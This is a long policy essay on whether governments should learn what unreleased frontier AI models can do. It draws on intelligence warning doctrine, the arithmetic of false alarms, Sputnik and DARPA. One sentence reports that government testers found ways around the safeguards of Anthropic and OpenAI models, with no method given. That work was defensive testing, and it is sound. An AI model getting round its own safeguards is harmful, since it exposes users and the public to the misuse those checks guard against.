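# Strategic surprise and the national security case for knowing unreleased frontier AI capabilities

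## What is the argument for knowing unreleased AI capabilities?

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and run them internally for months before the public can use them. These models can find software flaws that an attacker could exploit, and they may help someone design a biological weapon. The national security argument is that governments should learn what the models can do before they are released, because a government cannot prepare for a capability it does not know exists. The aim is to avoid strategic surprise, which is an event or capability that changes a state's security position and that the state failed to expect or prepare for.

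*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a Hoover Institution essay, is the fullest statement of the case and predates most of the events that now illustrate it. It considers what might happen if enemies with AI tools could spring a "world-changing surprise" on the United States and its allies. It argues that governments should assess such threats themselves, develop countermeasures and fund preparedness. To do this, it argues, they would need continuous knowledge of the most advanced models and access to them, if only to judge when to take extraordinary measures to secure those models.

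CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reaches a similar place from a historical contrast. Washington had a direct hand in earlier technologies through funding and development, whereas critical information about frontier AI is "siloed in private companies", and neither government nor civil society can respond properly to what it cannot see. The most specific demand comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, a memo for IAPS, observed that the US government's testing agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release, and asked for agreements on the models that stay inside. (The title refers to Claude Mythos Preview, whose cyber capabilities its developer, Anthropic, judged too dangerous for public release.)

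### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. Its developer first trains it by adjusting a very large neural network, using data and practice tasks, until it performs well. According to *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), training the largest current models took more than ten billion times as much computing as training the largest models of 2010.

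An unreleased model is one that exists inside a laboratory, and may be in heavy use there, but is not available to the public. After training a model, staff test it, refine it and, increasingly, put it to work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists writing code, generating training data, running evaluations and helping with AI research as uses of such models. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex releases.

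The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remain unreleased for months, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney in AI Frontiers. Part of the delay is for safety testing, and part may be commercial, since a company whose model speeds up research has little reason to sell the same help to its rivals. For that reason, companies may never release some models.

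A company can release a model to a few trusted partners, sell access through an interface that it controls and can monitor, or publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Because a company cannot withdraw access to an open-weight model after publishing it, Zelikow and colleagues wanted a presumption against releasing the weights of a frontier model that no independent body had evaluated.

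### Three degrees of knowing

At the most basic level, officials hear that a model exists and roughly what it can do. An Anthropic official said that the company briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend American civilian networks, before releasing Mythos. But Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA was not among the more than 40 organisations with access to the model. An agency that has been briefed but has no access cannot run the model against the systems it protects to find out which are vulnerable.

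A government learns more if it sees test results. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report, among other things, how their internal models score on a few public benchmarks, how long the models work without human steering, and whether they show a step change over public models in a field such as cyber-offence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that companies write a system card, a document describing a model's capabilities and tests, before they use the model internally, and that they share the card with selected government bodies. This arrangement is weak because the company picks the tests and reports the scores. "Companies should not grade their own homework," Zelikow and colleagues wrote, though they accepted that it might be wasteful for governments to repeat every expensive evaluation. They thought it indispensable that governments have the competence to judge the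 companies' work.

Government staff can also test the model themselves. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Its agreements with five developers let it work in classified settings, and the developers supply versions with weaker safeguards. The argument for this access is that companies lack the threat intelligence that governments hold and have no commercial reason to find out what a hostile state could train their models to do. There is also some evidence that outside testers find weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues note that CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI, which the companies then strengthened.

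Direct testing still gives a partial view. Pruet and colleagues point out that a model that fails a task with little computing time to reason may succeed with more, so a test that limits this time can understate the model's capability. Tests can also overstate capability. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, stresses that success on a benchmark differs from usefulness in a real operation, and that developers concede this themselves.

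### The argument in five premises

Writers on the subject seldom set the argument out in full. Made explicit, it runs like this:

1. Capabilities that matter decisively for defence appear first inside laboratories.
2. Public evidence does not reveal those capabilities in time.
3. Defences take longer to build than the gap between a model's release and its misuse.
4. A government that learned earlier would use the extra time.
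5. The cost of giving the government this knowledge, including the cost to public accountability, is acceptable.

Therefore governments should learn of such capabilities before release. The conclusion depends on all five premises, which may hold more strongly for some threats than for others. If defences against cyberattack are slow to build but defences against another threat are quick to build, the argument may succeed for cyberattack and fail for the other threat.

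Any new capability of a model exists inside the laboratory before the model is released. It is less certain that the capabilities that matter for defence appear first in these laboratories and not somewhere else. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, assert without argument that internal models are the first to develop capabilities in cyberoffence and bioweapon design. Zelikow and colleagues are more careful in the Hoover essay, and two of their points weaken the argument. They allow that a hostile state might achieve surprise with a model quite unlike anything Western companies are building, in which case close knowledge of those companies would give no direct warning. They also recall that the pioneers of a technology are often the people most surprised by its uses; the builders of the first computers expected very little of them. If a laboratory has not discovered what its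 own model can do, officials will not find out by asking the laboratory, though they might by testing the model.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments and the public generally lack basic visibility into how companies use AI internally. It contrasts this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. Some information about unreleased models does become public. Anthropic voluntarily published detailed benchmark results for Mythos before releasing it, and reported a large jump in the model's cyber capabilities. The argument for knowing unreleased capabilities therefore depends on how far governments can rely on voluntary disclosure and how much outsiders can infer without it.

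Some people who reject much of the rest of the argument agree that defences are slow. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against heavy state intervention. But they grant that an attacker, unlike a business or a hospital, can cause harm without first going through the slow process of adopting a new technology across an organisation. The Hoover essay adds a reason by analogy with vaccine design, where scientists often have to work with the pathogen itself. Defences against advanced AI will probably involve advanced AI in the same way. If so, a briefing is not enough for some defensive work, which can start only when defenders get access to the model.

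A government might not use the time that early knowledge of AI capabilities gives it. Pruet and colleagues hold that security planning will depend on better information from the AI laboratories, a view one would expect from people who work at one. But some of their own interviews with senior security figures suggest that lack of information is not the only problem. One interviewee told them, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thought that AI's effect on the military would depend mostly on whether the services could absorb it. He was speaking of the armed forces' own use of AI, so his remark applies only partly to defence against someone else's, but an institution that is slow to adopt AI may well be slow to defend against it.

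The last premise concerns the harm that knowing can cause, which depends heavily on how much is known. Test results can expose a company's research strategy, and news that a rival has moved its computing power to internal use could push others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and sending the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. Harm to the public is harder to contain. CSET sees a case for keeping some frontier capabilities ambiguous for a while to give policymakers time to respond, but it also gives strong reasons against this, namely that civil society cannot act on what it does not know and that secrecy creates mistrust abroad.

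Critics of securitisation, the recasting of an issue as a security threat, make this point more strongly. RUSI objects that the United States uses a classified threshold to decide which models to preview, while the European Union claims comparable powers under a published statute. It does not regard government access as illegitimate in itself. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, warned in The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026) of a few people controlling a powerful technology "without democratic transparency and accountability". Coleman was objecting to government control over releases, which goes further than knowing about capabilities, but an official who learns of a dangerous model will be tempted to hold it back.

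### Lead time against response time

Whether early knowledge does any good comes down to a comparison of two durations. Lead time is the time between a government's learning of a capability and its first hostile use. Response time is the time that the government and its partners need to decide on a defensive measure and put it in place. Warning helps only if lead time exceeds response time:

notice before release + gap from release to hostile use > time to decide + time to act

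In an invented example, hostile use begins two months after release, officials need two months to decide on a measure, and the measure takes four months to carry out. A government that learns of the capability on release day has two months to do six months of work. If it learns five months before release, it has seven months and finishes with one to spare. But if officials take four months to decide, the response takes eight months and the same five months' notice is too short. This is why Rosen and Covino want agencies to settle in advance which signs of a dangerous capability will trigger which response. On the original figures, a month's notice, roughly what Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 offers on a voluntary basis, would give the government three of the six months it needs.

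Hostile use may begin before a model's release, which would shorten the government's lead time. IAPS's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* treats the theft of internal models as the real risk to the United States. If the government has five months' notice of a release, but a thief takes the model four months before release and uses it at once, the government has one month of lead time. Officials can try to lengthen the notice by asking for a slower release. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the White House's request, having already shown the government what the models could do, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The company agreed reluctantly, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government "picking the customers".

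A government will have many measures to carry out, each with its own response time, and early knowledge changes the outcome only for those of intermediate length. In the example above, a measure that takes two weeks can wait for release, while one that takes three years would be late even with five months' notice, so there is no sense in waiting for a warning before starting it.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue, in effect, that this middle band is narrow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they made resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, their main answer to catastrophic risk, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction". They estimate that the public can use frontier capabilities within a few months at most, which is too little time to build much. They also doubt that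 a federal government slowed by decades of accumulated procedure would build what it could in that time. Still, in a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, written when the executive order was only a rumour, they conceded that pre-release evaluations, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare, and they counted early warning systems among what a resilient government would need.

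## What does intelligence doctrine say about surprise and warning?

American intelligence agencies have run formal warning systems against military attack since the late 1940s, and the people who ran or studied these systems wrote a lot about why they fail. Most of this work concerns an enemy army preparing to strike. A private company with a powerful AI model is in a different position, so only some of the lessons apply.

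The classic study of surprise is *Pearl Harbor*, in which the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States. She found that the government had already held many of the relevant facts, but they were scattered among several agencies. Some signals, or evidence of the real attack, were lost in noise, or evidence that pointed elsewhere, such as to a Japanese advance into Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed other signals, and security rules kept some from the people who needed them. In the foreword, Thomas Schelling blamed "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely".

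In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Erik Dahl compares attacks that succeeded with attacks that intelligence helped to stop. He finds that the difference was precise, tactical-level intelligence that reached decision-makers willing to listen. He disputes the view that governments usually have the evidence and fail to connect it. According to a review from Air University Press, Dahl says Washington lacked tactical intelligence before Pearl Harbor and its leaders reacted poorly to the intelligence they had.

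For AI, Wohlstetter's view implies that reports on every internal model could bury the one that matters, while Dahl's implies that officials need more precise information, which is a reason to give them access to the models. But the precise warnings in Dahl's cases described an attack, whereas a test result describes what a model can do and not who will use it, when or against whom. Dahl finds that general warnings of this kind seldom create urgency to act, even though leaders often ask for them. Software flaws are a partial exception, because a model that finds a flaw in a particular program shows the defender what to repair.

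### Warning as a judgement

Tactical warning is notice that attacking forces are already on their way. Strategic warning is an earlier judgement that an attack is likely at some point. American officials long expected the evidence to improve as an attack came closer. A 1966 national estimate held that intelligence was unlikely to detect a Soviet intention to attack until a few hours beforehand, if at all.

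Cynthia Grabo argued in *Strategic Warning*, an article that the CIA released in 1994, that the best evidence of an attack may come early and be followed by a lull. An army can hardly hide the movement of troops and supplies weeks or months ahead, but it can easily hide the last steps, such as issuing ammunition and giving the order. In 1945 the Japanese watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for seven months and correctly concluded that they would be ready to attack at any time after 1 August. The Japanese army in Manchuria still had no immediate warning of the attack, which came around midnight on 8 August.

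Grabo held that a warning is a conclusion an analyst reaches by reasoning and is always a matter of probability, not a complete fact that a good enough spy could deliver. She also held that no warning exists until the decision-maker knows he has received one. She criticized agencies that searched their old reports after a disaster for ominous phrases that no busy official would have noticed. Proctor (2024), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, likewise treats warning as communication meant to produce an informed response. By this standard, an alarming test result deep inside a model's long system card is not yet a warning.

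Under an old military precept, analysts should estimate what an enemy can do, not what he intends to do. Grabo accepted only part of this, because national leaders want to know what an enemy will do, and analysts judge intentions every day whether they admit it or not. But she wanted analysts to assess capability first, and soberly. In November 1950, American and allied forces in Korea advanced towards the Chinese border with no defence prepared against a Chinese offensive, because their commanders presumed China did not intend one.

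She added that a large military buildup is often the best evidence of intention, since states rarely pay for one they do not expect to use. That inference fails for AI companies. A company trains a model to be good at code because customers pay for code, and the model also becomes good at finding exploitable flaws. The capability is real, but it is not evidence that anyone plans to attack.

### How an indicator system works

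From about 1948, American agencies drew up indicator lists. An indicator is a step that an adversary must take, or might well take, before attacking. An indication is information that the step is happening. Calling up reservists is an indicator, and a report that a certain country called up its reservists on Tuesday is an indication. The system works like this:

1. Analysts choose the event they want to warn of and list the steps that ought to come before it. They draw on logic and history, on the adversary's military doctrine, and on what the adversary did in its last crisis.
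2. They make each step specific. "Mobilisation" becomes a dozen separate actions that someone could observe.
3. They send the list to the people who collect intelligence, ideally with instructions on what to look for in each place.
4. They enter every indication in a chronology, under the date when it happened and not the date when they heard of it. Events that seemed unrelated may turn out to have begun in the same week.
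5. They judge how probable the attack is and tell the decision-maker plainly.

Ticking items off the list does not replace the last step, because even a real crisis produces only some of the items and collectors see only some of those. The order of events can also mislead. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised in early May, and cases like this led analysts to stop sorting most indicators into long-term and short-term.

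A list for AI would end with a different event, a laboratory having a model with a capability that requires a new defence. A short version might look like this.

| Indicator | Innocent explanation | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| An internal test shows a sharp jump in cyber or biological skill | The test was faulty, or its answers were in the training data | Company staff; outsiders only if the company tells them |
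| The company restricts which of its own staff may use the model | Ordinary commercial secrecy | Company staff; outsiders through a leak |
| The company moves computing power from customers to internal work | It is training the next model | The company and perhaps its cloud supplier |
| Software makers receive a burst of serious flaw reports from one laboratory | The laboratory hired good human researchers | Software makers at once; the public after the repairs |
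| The company gives a few security organisations early access | Marketing | The partners; the public if anyone announces it |
| The company delays a planned release | Bugs, cost or commercial timing | Anyone, if the company had announced a date |

An outsider would mainly see the indicators in the bottom half of the table. These are decisions a company makes after it learns of the capability, so they appear late, and each has an ordinary explanation that is usually correct. The most informative indicator is the test result in the top row, which outsiders cannot see unless the company shares it.

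The list is also weaker than the military lists it derives from, and better intelligence collection would not fix this. An army has to supply its troops and alert or move them before it can invade, but a company can hold a dangerous model without restricting its staff, delaying the model's release or telling any partner, particularly if it has not noticed the danger. Finding none of the listed signs is therefore poor reassurance. Nobody has had much chance to check such a list against events, either. Western analysts corrected their Soviet lists after watching the invasion of Czechoslovakia, but in the clearest AI case so far, Claude Mythos Preview, the company announced the capability itself.

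### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose an agency reviews 1,000 unreleased models and updates over several years, and ten of them have a capability that calls for a new defence. Its indicator flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

dangerous models flagged: 0.90 × 10 = 9

harmless models flagged: 0.10 × 990 = 99

share of alarms that are false: 99 ÷ (9 + 99) = 92 per cent

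The indicator classifies nine models in ten correctly, but eleven of every twelve alarms are false. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to one, so a small error rate among them produces far more alarms than the dangerous models do. The agency also misses one of the ten dangerous models.

A more sensitive indicator would hardly help, because even if it caught all ten dangerous models, 91 per cent of its alarms would still be false. Cutting the share of harmless models wrongly flagged from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would help much more, reducing false alarms to 52 per cent of the total. The agency could also look only at the most capable models. If one in ten of those were dangerous, half of the original indicator's alarms would be correct.

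The agency could instead wait for two indicators before raising an alarm. If both are as good as the original and their errors are independent, the share of alarms that are false falls to 55 per cent, but the agency now misses about two of the ten dangerous models. The indicators in the table are not independent, however. A faulty test that exaggerates a model's skill may lead the company to restrict access and then delay the release, so an analyst could count three indications that all result from the same error.

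If an alarm has one chance in twelve of being right, a measure that would prevent the harm entirely is worth taking when the harm is more than twelve times the measure's cost. An emergency programme to replace software across the power grid might not meet that threshold. A few days of testing easily would, and the results could then be used to decide whether the expensive programme should go ahead. Even so, 108 alarms would require 108 tests, far more than CAISI had run by May 2026.

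*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, treats the analyst's problem as a choice between alerting the decision-maker now and waiting for more information. The analyst assigns a probability to each possible course of events and revises it as signals arrive. Waiting reduces false alarms, but in the case of an AI capability it also leaves less time to prepare.

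False alarms also do harm later, because people stop listening to warnings. Earlier alarms had lowered America's guard before Pearl Harbor, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. Grabo recalled that for at least a year before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, about one report a month had named a date for the attack. Analysts gave the report that named June no more credence than the others, and had no reason to, because its source was doubtful.

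Some warnings that look like false alarms were accurate when given. Grabo cites a study of 162 military operations with a planned date, of which about 44 per cent started late. An agent who correctly reports the original date of such an operation looks unreliable when that date passes without an attack. A successful warning can also look wrong, because an attacker who sees that he has lost surprise may call off the attack. An official who warns of a model's hacking skill may face this problem. If software makers repair the flaws it could exploit in time and nothing happens, critics can cite that as proof that he exaggerated.

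### Surprise despite warning

In the winter of 1939–40, Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin nearly every date that Hitler set for attacking in the west. Hitler reportedly postponed the attack 29 times. When Oster gave a week's notice of the real date, 10 May 1940, the Dutch did not alert their forces, though the Belgians put theirs on general alert. Germany defeated both countries within three weeks.

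China's intervention in Korea followed a similar course. On 3 October 1950, Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador that China would enter the war if American and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel, which divided Korea. Chinese troops were fighting in Korea by late October. On 15 November, the American interagency committee that judged enemy intentions gave a fairly substantial warning of a major intervention. Nobody ordered the American and UN forces to stop advancing, and the Chinese offensive began on 26 November.

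The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. He blamed them mostly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less on analysts who miss relevant data. He later called this pattern "surprise despite warning". Leaders have respectable reasons for dismissing warnings. They have other urgent business, they remember false alarms, and defensive measures cost money even when they prove unnecessary. Betts also doubted the usual remedies, such as reorganising the agencies, appointing a devil's advocate and planning for the worst case. Some take more time than leaders have, and others create new problems while solving old ones. For instance, an analyst who always reports the worst case will raise many false alarms.

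Officials can lose a warning at many points before it reaches a leader. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, describes a chain that starts with an enemy's action, which an intelligence service may not observe, and passes through analysts to decision-makers. Anyone along the chain can misread the evidence. Ikani's *Beyond the Binary* (2025) places the outcomes of warnings on a spectrum from full success to complete failure, and Belgium in 1940 belongs somewhere in the middle. A warning about an AI model could easily succeed only in part too, with large software firms protected but not small hospitals.

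The argument about unreleased models assumes that a government that learned earlier would use the extra time, and this is the premise on which this history casts the most doubt. The Dutch had months of excellent information and did not use it. Access to laboratories improves the information, but Betts argues that the information was seldom the main problem.

### A company in place of an enemy

Classical warning is difficult largely because the enemy hides his intentions. An American AI company has no plan of attack to hide, and officials can ask what its models can do, test them, and ask when it intends to release them. Unless someone steals a model first, officials can know the earliest date of public access with far more confidence than Grabo's colleagues could know the date of an invasion. A foreign intelligence service trying to steal a model would hide its intentions, so the classical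 methods would apply to it with little change.

Warning about technology is in some ways a separate task. Langan-Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, want strategic warning to cover the emergence of new technologies and uses their makers did not intend, because it may be too late to prepare after release. CIA doctrine had already left room for this, since its account of strategic warning included changes in an enemy's means of doing damage and in the likelihood of an attack.

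With AI, though, officials may learn how damage could be done before they know of any enemy. The eventual attacker may be a criminal who has not yet thought of the attack, and an agency cannot identify him by observing a laboratory. Under the old precept about capabilities, a defender who cannot know intentions prepares for what someone could do, so he has to know what that is. This is the best support that warning doctrine gives to the case for knowing about unreleased models. The preparation may also be less wasteful than in the military case, because a repaired flaw stays repaired even if no one meant to exploit it, while troops who stand down after a false alarm have gained little.

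The precept has a limit, because a capable model might assist thousands of different attacks and no government can prepare for all of them. Judging which attacks are likely requires the threat intelligence that governments hold, but the companies are the ones who know the models. The relevant information is therefore divided between institutions, as it was in 1941. If a government collects test results but does not compare them with its own intelligence, the information will still be divided, but within the government.

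Asking a company about its model also has limits, because officials get answers only to the questions they think of. Schelling's complaint about familiar dangers therefore applies to them too. If they ask only about hacking and pathogens, they may hear nothing about a capability that belongs to neither. A firm may also exaggerate a model's power to impress investors, or play it down to avoid restrictions. This is milder than an enemy's deception, but it is another reason for officials to test the model themselves.

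Secrecy may do more damage here than it did in the military cases. In October 1962, for the week between the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba and President Kennedy's announcement, American intelligence agencies could not mention the missiles in their usual publications. That was tolerable because the president and the armed forces, who had to act, knew about them. Much of the defence against an AI-assisted cyberattack falls to software firms, hospitals and water companies, where few people hold security clearances, so a warning that stays classified would not reach the people who would install the fix.

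## What do Sputnik and DARPA teach about technological surprise?

Technological surprise is strategic surprise that comes from a technology, or a use of one, that the defender did not expect. The standard American example is Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. The United States responded by founding the research agency now called DARPA to prevent such surprises. But Sputnik surprised the American public much more than the American government, so it only weakly supports the claim that governments suffer because they do not know what is coming.

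### What Washington knew

The National Security Council's *NSC 5520* (1955), the policy paper behind the American satellite programme, predicted "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for whichever country launched first, and that other countries would see the link between satellites and long-range missiles. Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser to President Eisenhower, attached a letter calling the matter "a race that we cannot afford to lose". He also wrote that an American satellite might stir up "potentially boundless fears".

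Eisenhower approved a satellite but did not treat it as a race. He wanted a scientific project that would establish the right to fly over other countries in space without slowing the military's missile development or exposing its technology. His administration therefore chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which was still under development, over an Army proposal that could have been ready a year sooner.

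The Soviet Union did little to hide its plans. Radio Moscow announced in January 1955 that a launch might come in the near future, according to NASA's *Seeking Government Support for a Satellite Program*. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) reports that the CIA estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do so that year. In the summer of 1957, a Soviet scientist told the press that the launch would come "in the next few months".

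Ryan and Keeley, writing in the CIA's own journal, count this as a success for intelligence, but the record they present is more mixed. The CIA says on its website that its analysts reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent, but the analysts hedged in the article they published that month. On 5 July the agency's director, Allen Dulles, wrote that the evidence was too thin to put a probability on the date. In an internal review in 1958, the CIA admitted that it had said the Soviets could launch a satellite but had never predicted that they would.

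Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence, said years later that she had better information by May 1957, a launch window of 20 September to 4 October. By her account, the colonel who ran the missile division of the CIA's science office refused to pass this to policymakers because he did not believe Soviet public statements. Ryan and Keeley found no report that specific from before July, so she may have misremembered how early or how precise her information was. An exact date would probably not have changed much, because Eisenhower already believed that a launch was coming and thought it would do little harm.

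### The reaction

Eisenhower was right that the satellite threatened nobody, but he misjudged how people would react to it. Five days after the launch he told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He had good reason, because photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown him that Soviet missile development was not far ahead of America's. But he did not mention the photographs, and neither the press nor the public believed him. An Ohio congressman accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch". The agency had told only a few senior members of Congress about the U-2, and the congressman was almost certainly not among them.

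James Killian, who became Eisenhower's science adviser after the launch, thought the public's ignorance of America's own programmes had added to the alarm. In November Dulles advised the president to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower declined. The secrecy did harm at home. It also hid less from the Soviets than it might seem, because their radar had tracked the U-2 from its first flights over their territory in 1956.

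Officials therefore need more than a briefing on what an unreleased AI model can do. They also have to judge how the public, markets and allies will react when they find out, and a small group that has known for months may be badly placed to judge that.

### The missile gap

Much of the fear in 1957 was about the rocket that launched Sputnik. American planners in 1955 had in mind a satellite of five to ten pounds, and Sputnik weighed about 180. The Soviets had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile that August, and the CIA's deputy director could not confirm or deny the claim when a congressional subcommittee asked about it. After Sputnik, a panel of missile experts told Dulles that the United States was two to three years behind the Soviets in experience with ballistic missiles, and politicians began to speak of a "missile gap".

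In the late 1950s, American analysts could estimate how many missiles Soviet factories were able to build, but not how many they had built. They thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such estimates by boasting that his country turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. U-2 pilots had photographed few missiles, but they had covered only part of the country, so analysts could not rule out more elsewhere.

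In August 1960 the first successful Corona reconnaissance satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 American analysts had cut their estimate of the Soviet missile force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant the missile gap was in America's favour. By then the United States had sped up its own missile programmes.

The government knew enough about Sputnik but misjudged its effect, whereas it overestimated the Soviet missile threat because it knew too little. Officials could also overestimate AI. If a company boasts about its models as Khrushchev did about his missiles, officials who cannot test them may pay for defences against a capability that does not exist. The usual argument for early access is that it reveals dangers governments would otherwise miss, but it could also show that a danger is smaller than people fear. This evidence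 would be less conclusive than Corona's photographs, which could show that a field held no missiles, because a model that fails a test may still have the capability.

### How later doctrine classified surprise

The fullest academic treatment of technological surprise is a 1987 article by the strategy scholar Michael Handel, "Technological Surprise in War". Handel defined it as the advantage one side gains by using a new weapon, or an old weapon in a new way, against an enemy who does not know of it or has no countermeasure ready. By this definition, an enemy who knows about the weapon can still be surprised. The advantage lasts only until the enemy finds a countermeasure.

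In the First World War, defenders had time to adapt to gas and tanks because the attackers started small. Germany's first large gas attack on the Western Front, in April 1915, broke open the Allied line near Ypres, but the Germans lacked the reserves to exploit the gap, and Allied troops had crude masks within days. When the British first used tanks, in September 1916, they had only about fifty, and the Germans learned about tanks without losing the battle. Defenders against AI may not get that time, because thousands of people can use a model's capabilities on the day a company releases it.

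The Defense Science Board (2009), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, sorted cases of what it called "capability surprise" into two groups. "Known surprises" are those that the United States should have seen coming but did not adequately prepare for. "Surprising surprises", despite the name, are those that somebody had raised but that were buried among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities. In nearly every case the board reviewed, someone had predicted the event, and the government had failed to decide which predictions to act on.

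That finding owes something to hindsight. If experts make thousands of predictions, one will match almost any event, and the board reviewed only surprises that happened, not predictions that came to nothing. It also faults President Roosevelt for losing two years after Albert Einstein warned him in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb, though Germany never came close to building one. Roosevelt would still have been wise to act sooner, given what he could have known at the time.

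The board also listed Sputnik and gave two causes: officials thought it was years away, and they had the "wrong value structure". The CIA's March 1957 estimate makes the first cause hard to accept. The second describes Eisenhower well, since he valued the science more than the prestige.

To manage surprise, the board proposed a sequence of steps:

1. Scan many possible threats and narrow them to the most worrying few.
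2. Study those few from the adversary's side, with simulations, experiments or prototypes.
3. Compare the result with what American forces can already do.
4. If that is not enough, weigh the options for closing the gap.
5. Give senior leaders a package they can decide on.

Access to unreleased models would help most with the first two steps. It would do little for the last, and the board thought governments mostly failed at deciding. The board wanted one new office to run the process and another to get equipment into the field quickly.

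The board listed cyberattack among the known surprises, along with attacks in space and nuclear attack. It said it might have included biological weapons but left them out because it was concentrating on threats to military operations. A government has therefore had reason to prepare for cyberattack since at least 2009, regardless of what any laboratory is building. But a government that expects cyberattacks only in general cannot know when a model will make them much easier, or which software is exposed.

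How much it matters to miss a specific advance depends on the defence. The board recalled that the United States failed to detect the Soviet Union's use of foreign technology to help make its submarines much quieter, but was prepared anyway because it had expected quieter submarines in general. A software company cannot prepare in the same way for a flaw it has not found, though it can make sure it is able to release fixes quickly.

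The National Research Council's *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013), written for the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard, built on the board's work and called such surprise inevitable. It defined a surprise as an event or capability that could affect the outcome of a mission and "for which preparations are not in place". Under this definition, as under Handel's, knowledge alone does not prevent surprise.

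### Does DARPA's method carry over?

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began work on 7 February 1958, four months after Sputnik, and added "Defense" to its name in 1972. Its first tasks were space, missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests, according to Van Atta (2008) in *50 Years of Bridging the Gap*. It soon lost most of its space work to the newly created NASA. The agency's mission was to prevent technological surprise, and later expanded to include surprising others, which Van Atta describes as "create surprise; don't just seek to avoid it".

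ARPA had no laboratories. Its programme managers picked ideas that might fail but would matter a great deal if they worked, and paid companies and universities to pursue them. In 1962 it set up an office for information processing under J. C. R. Licklider, who thought computers could be partners in human thinking and not just fast calculators. The office paid for much of the early work on interactive computing and for ARPANET, which grew into the internet. In the 1970s the agency funded research on stealth aircraft and precision weapons.

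Funding research this way also gave the government early knowledge of it. A programme manager who funds several rival teams knows what each is trying, what has failed and what may work in five years. A company that trains a frontier model with its own money doesn't owe the government this information. DARPA's budget, about $4 billion a year, is also far too small for the agency to regain its role as funder, since a leading AI company spends several times that. Testing agreements replace only part of what the agency used to learn, because officials see a model when it is nearly finished and may learn nothing about the research that will lead to the next one.

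With frontier AI, the state is also no longer the first user. The US Air Force flew stealth aircraft for years before the public knew of them, and no adversary could buy one. A company's own staff use a frontier model first, followed by its customers, who may include adversaries. That makes it hard to carry out the half of DARPA's mission that involves surprising others.

Early knowledge did not guarantee use, even when DARPA had paid for the work. Van Atta describes ideas that failed in the "valley of death" between a successful demonstration and a military service willing to buy. Drones needed a decade of special attention from senior Pentagon officials to survive it. His history, published in a volume for the agency's fiftieth anniversary, does not count the surprises prevented, which would be hard to do. The Defense Science Board's list of surprises continues long after 1958 and includes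 the Soviet biological weapons programme, the roadside bombs of the Iraq war and China's anti-satellite weapon.

DARPA can still be useful without funding frontier AI development. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, paid teams to build systems that automatically find and repair software flaws. The teams used commercial models from several leading laboratories. A defence built this way can be no better than the models that companies let the agency use.

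### "Sputnik moments" in AI

People have compared several events in AI to Sputnik. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, made the comparison about the victories of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, over the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. The victories shocked the Chinese public, and within two months of the last one, China's government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

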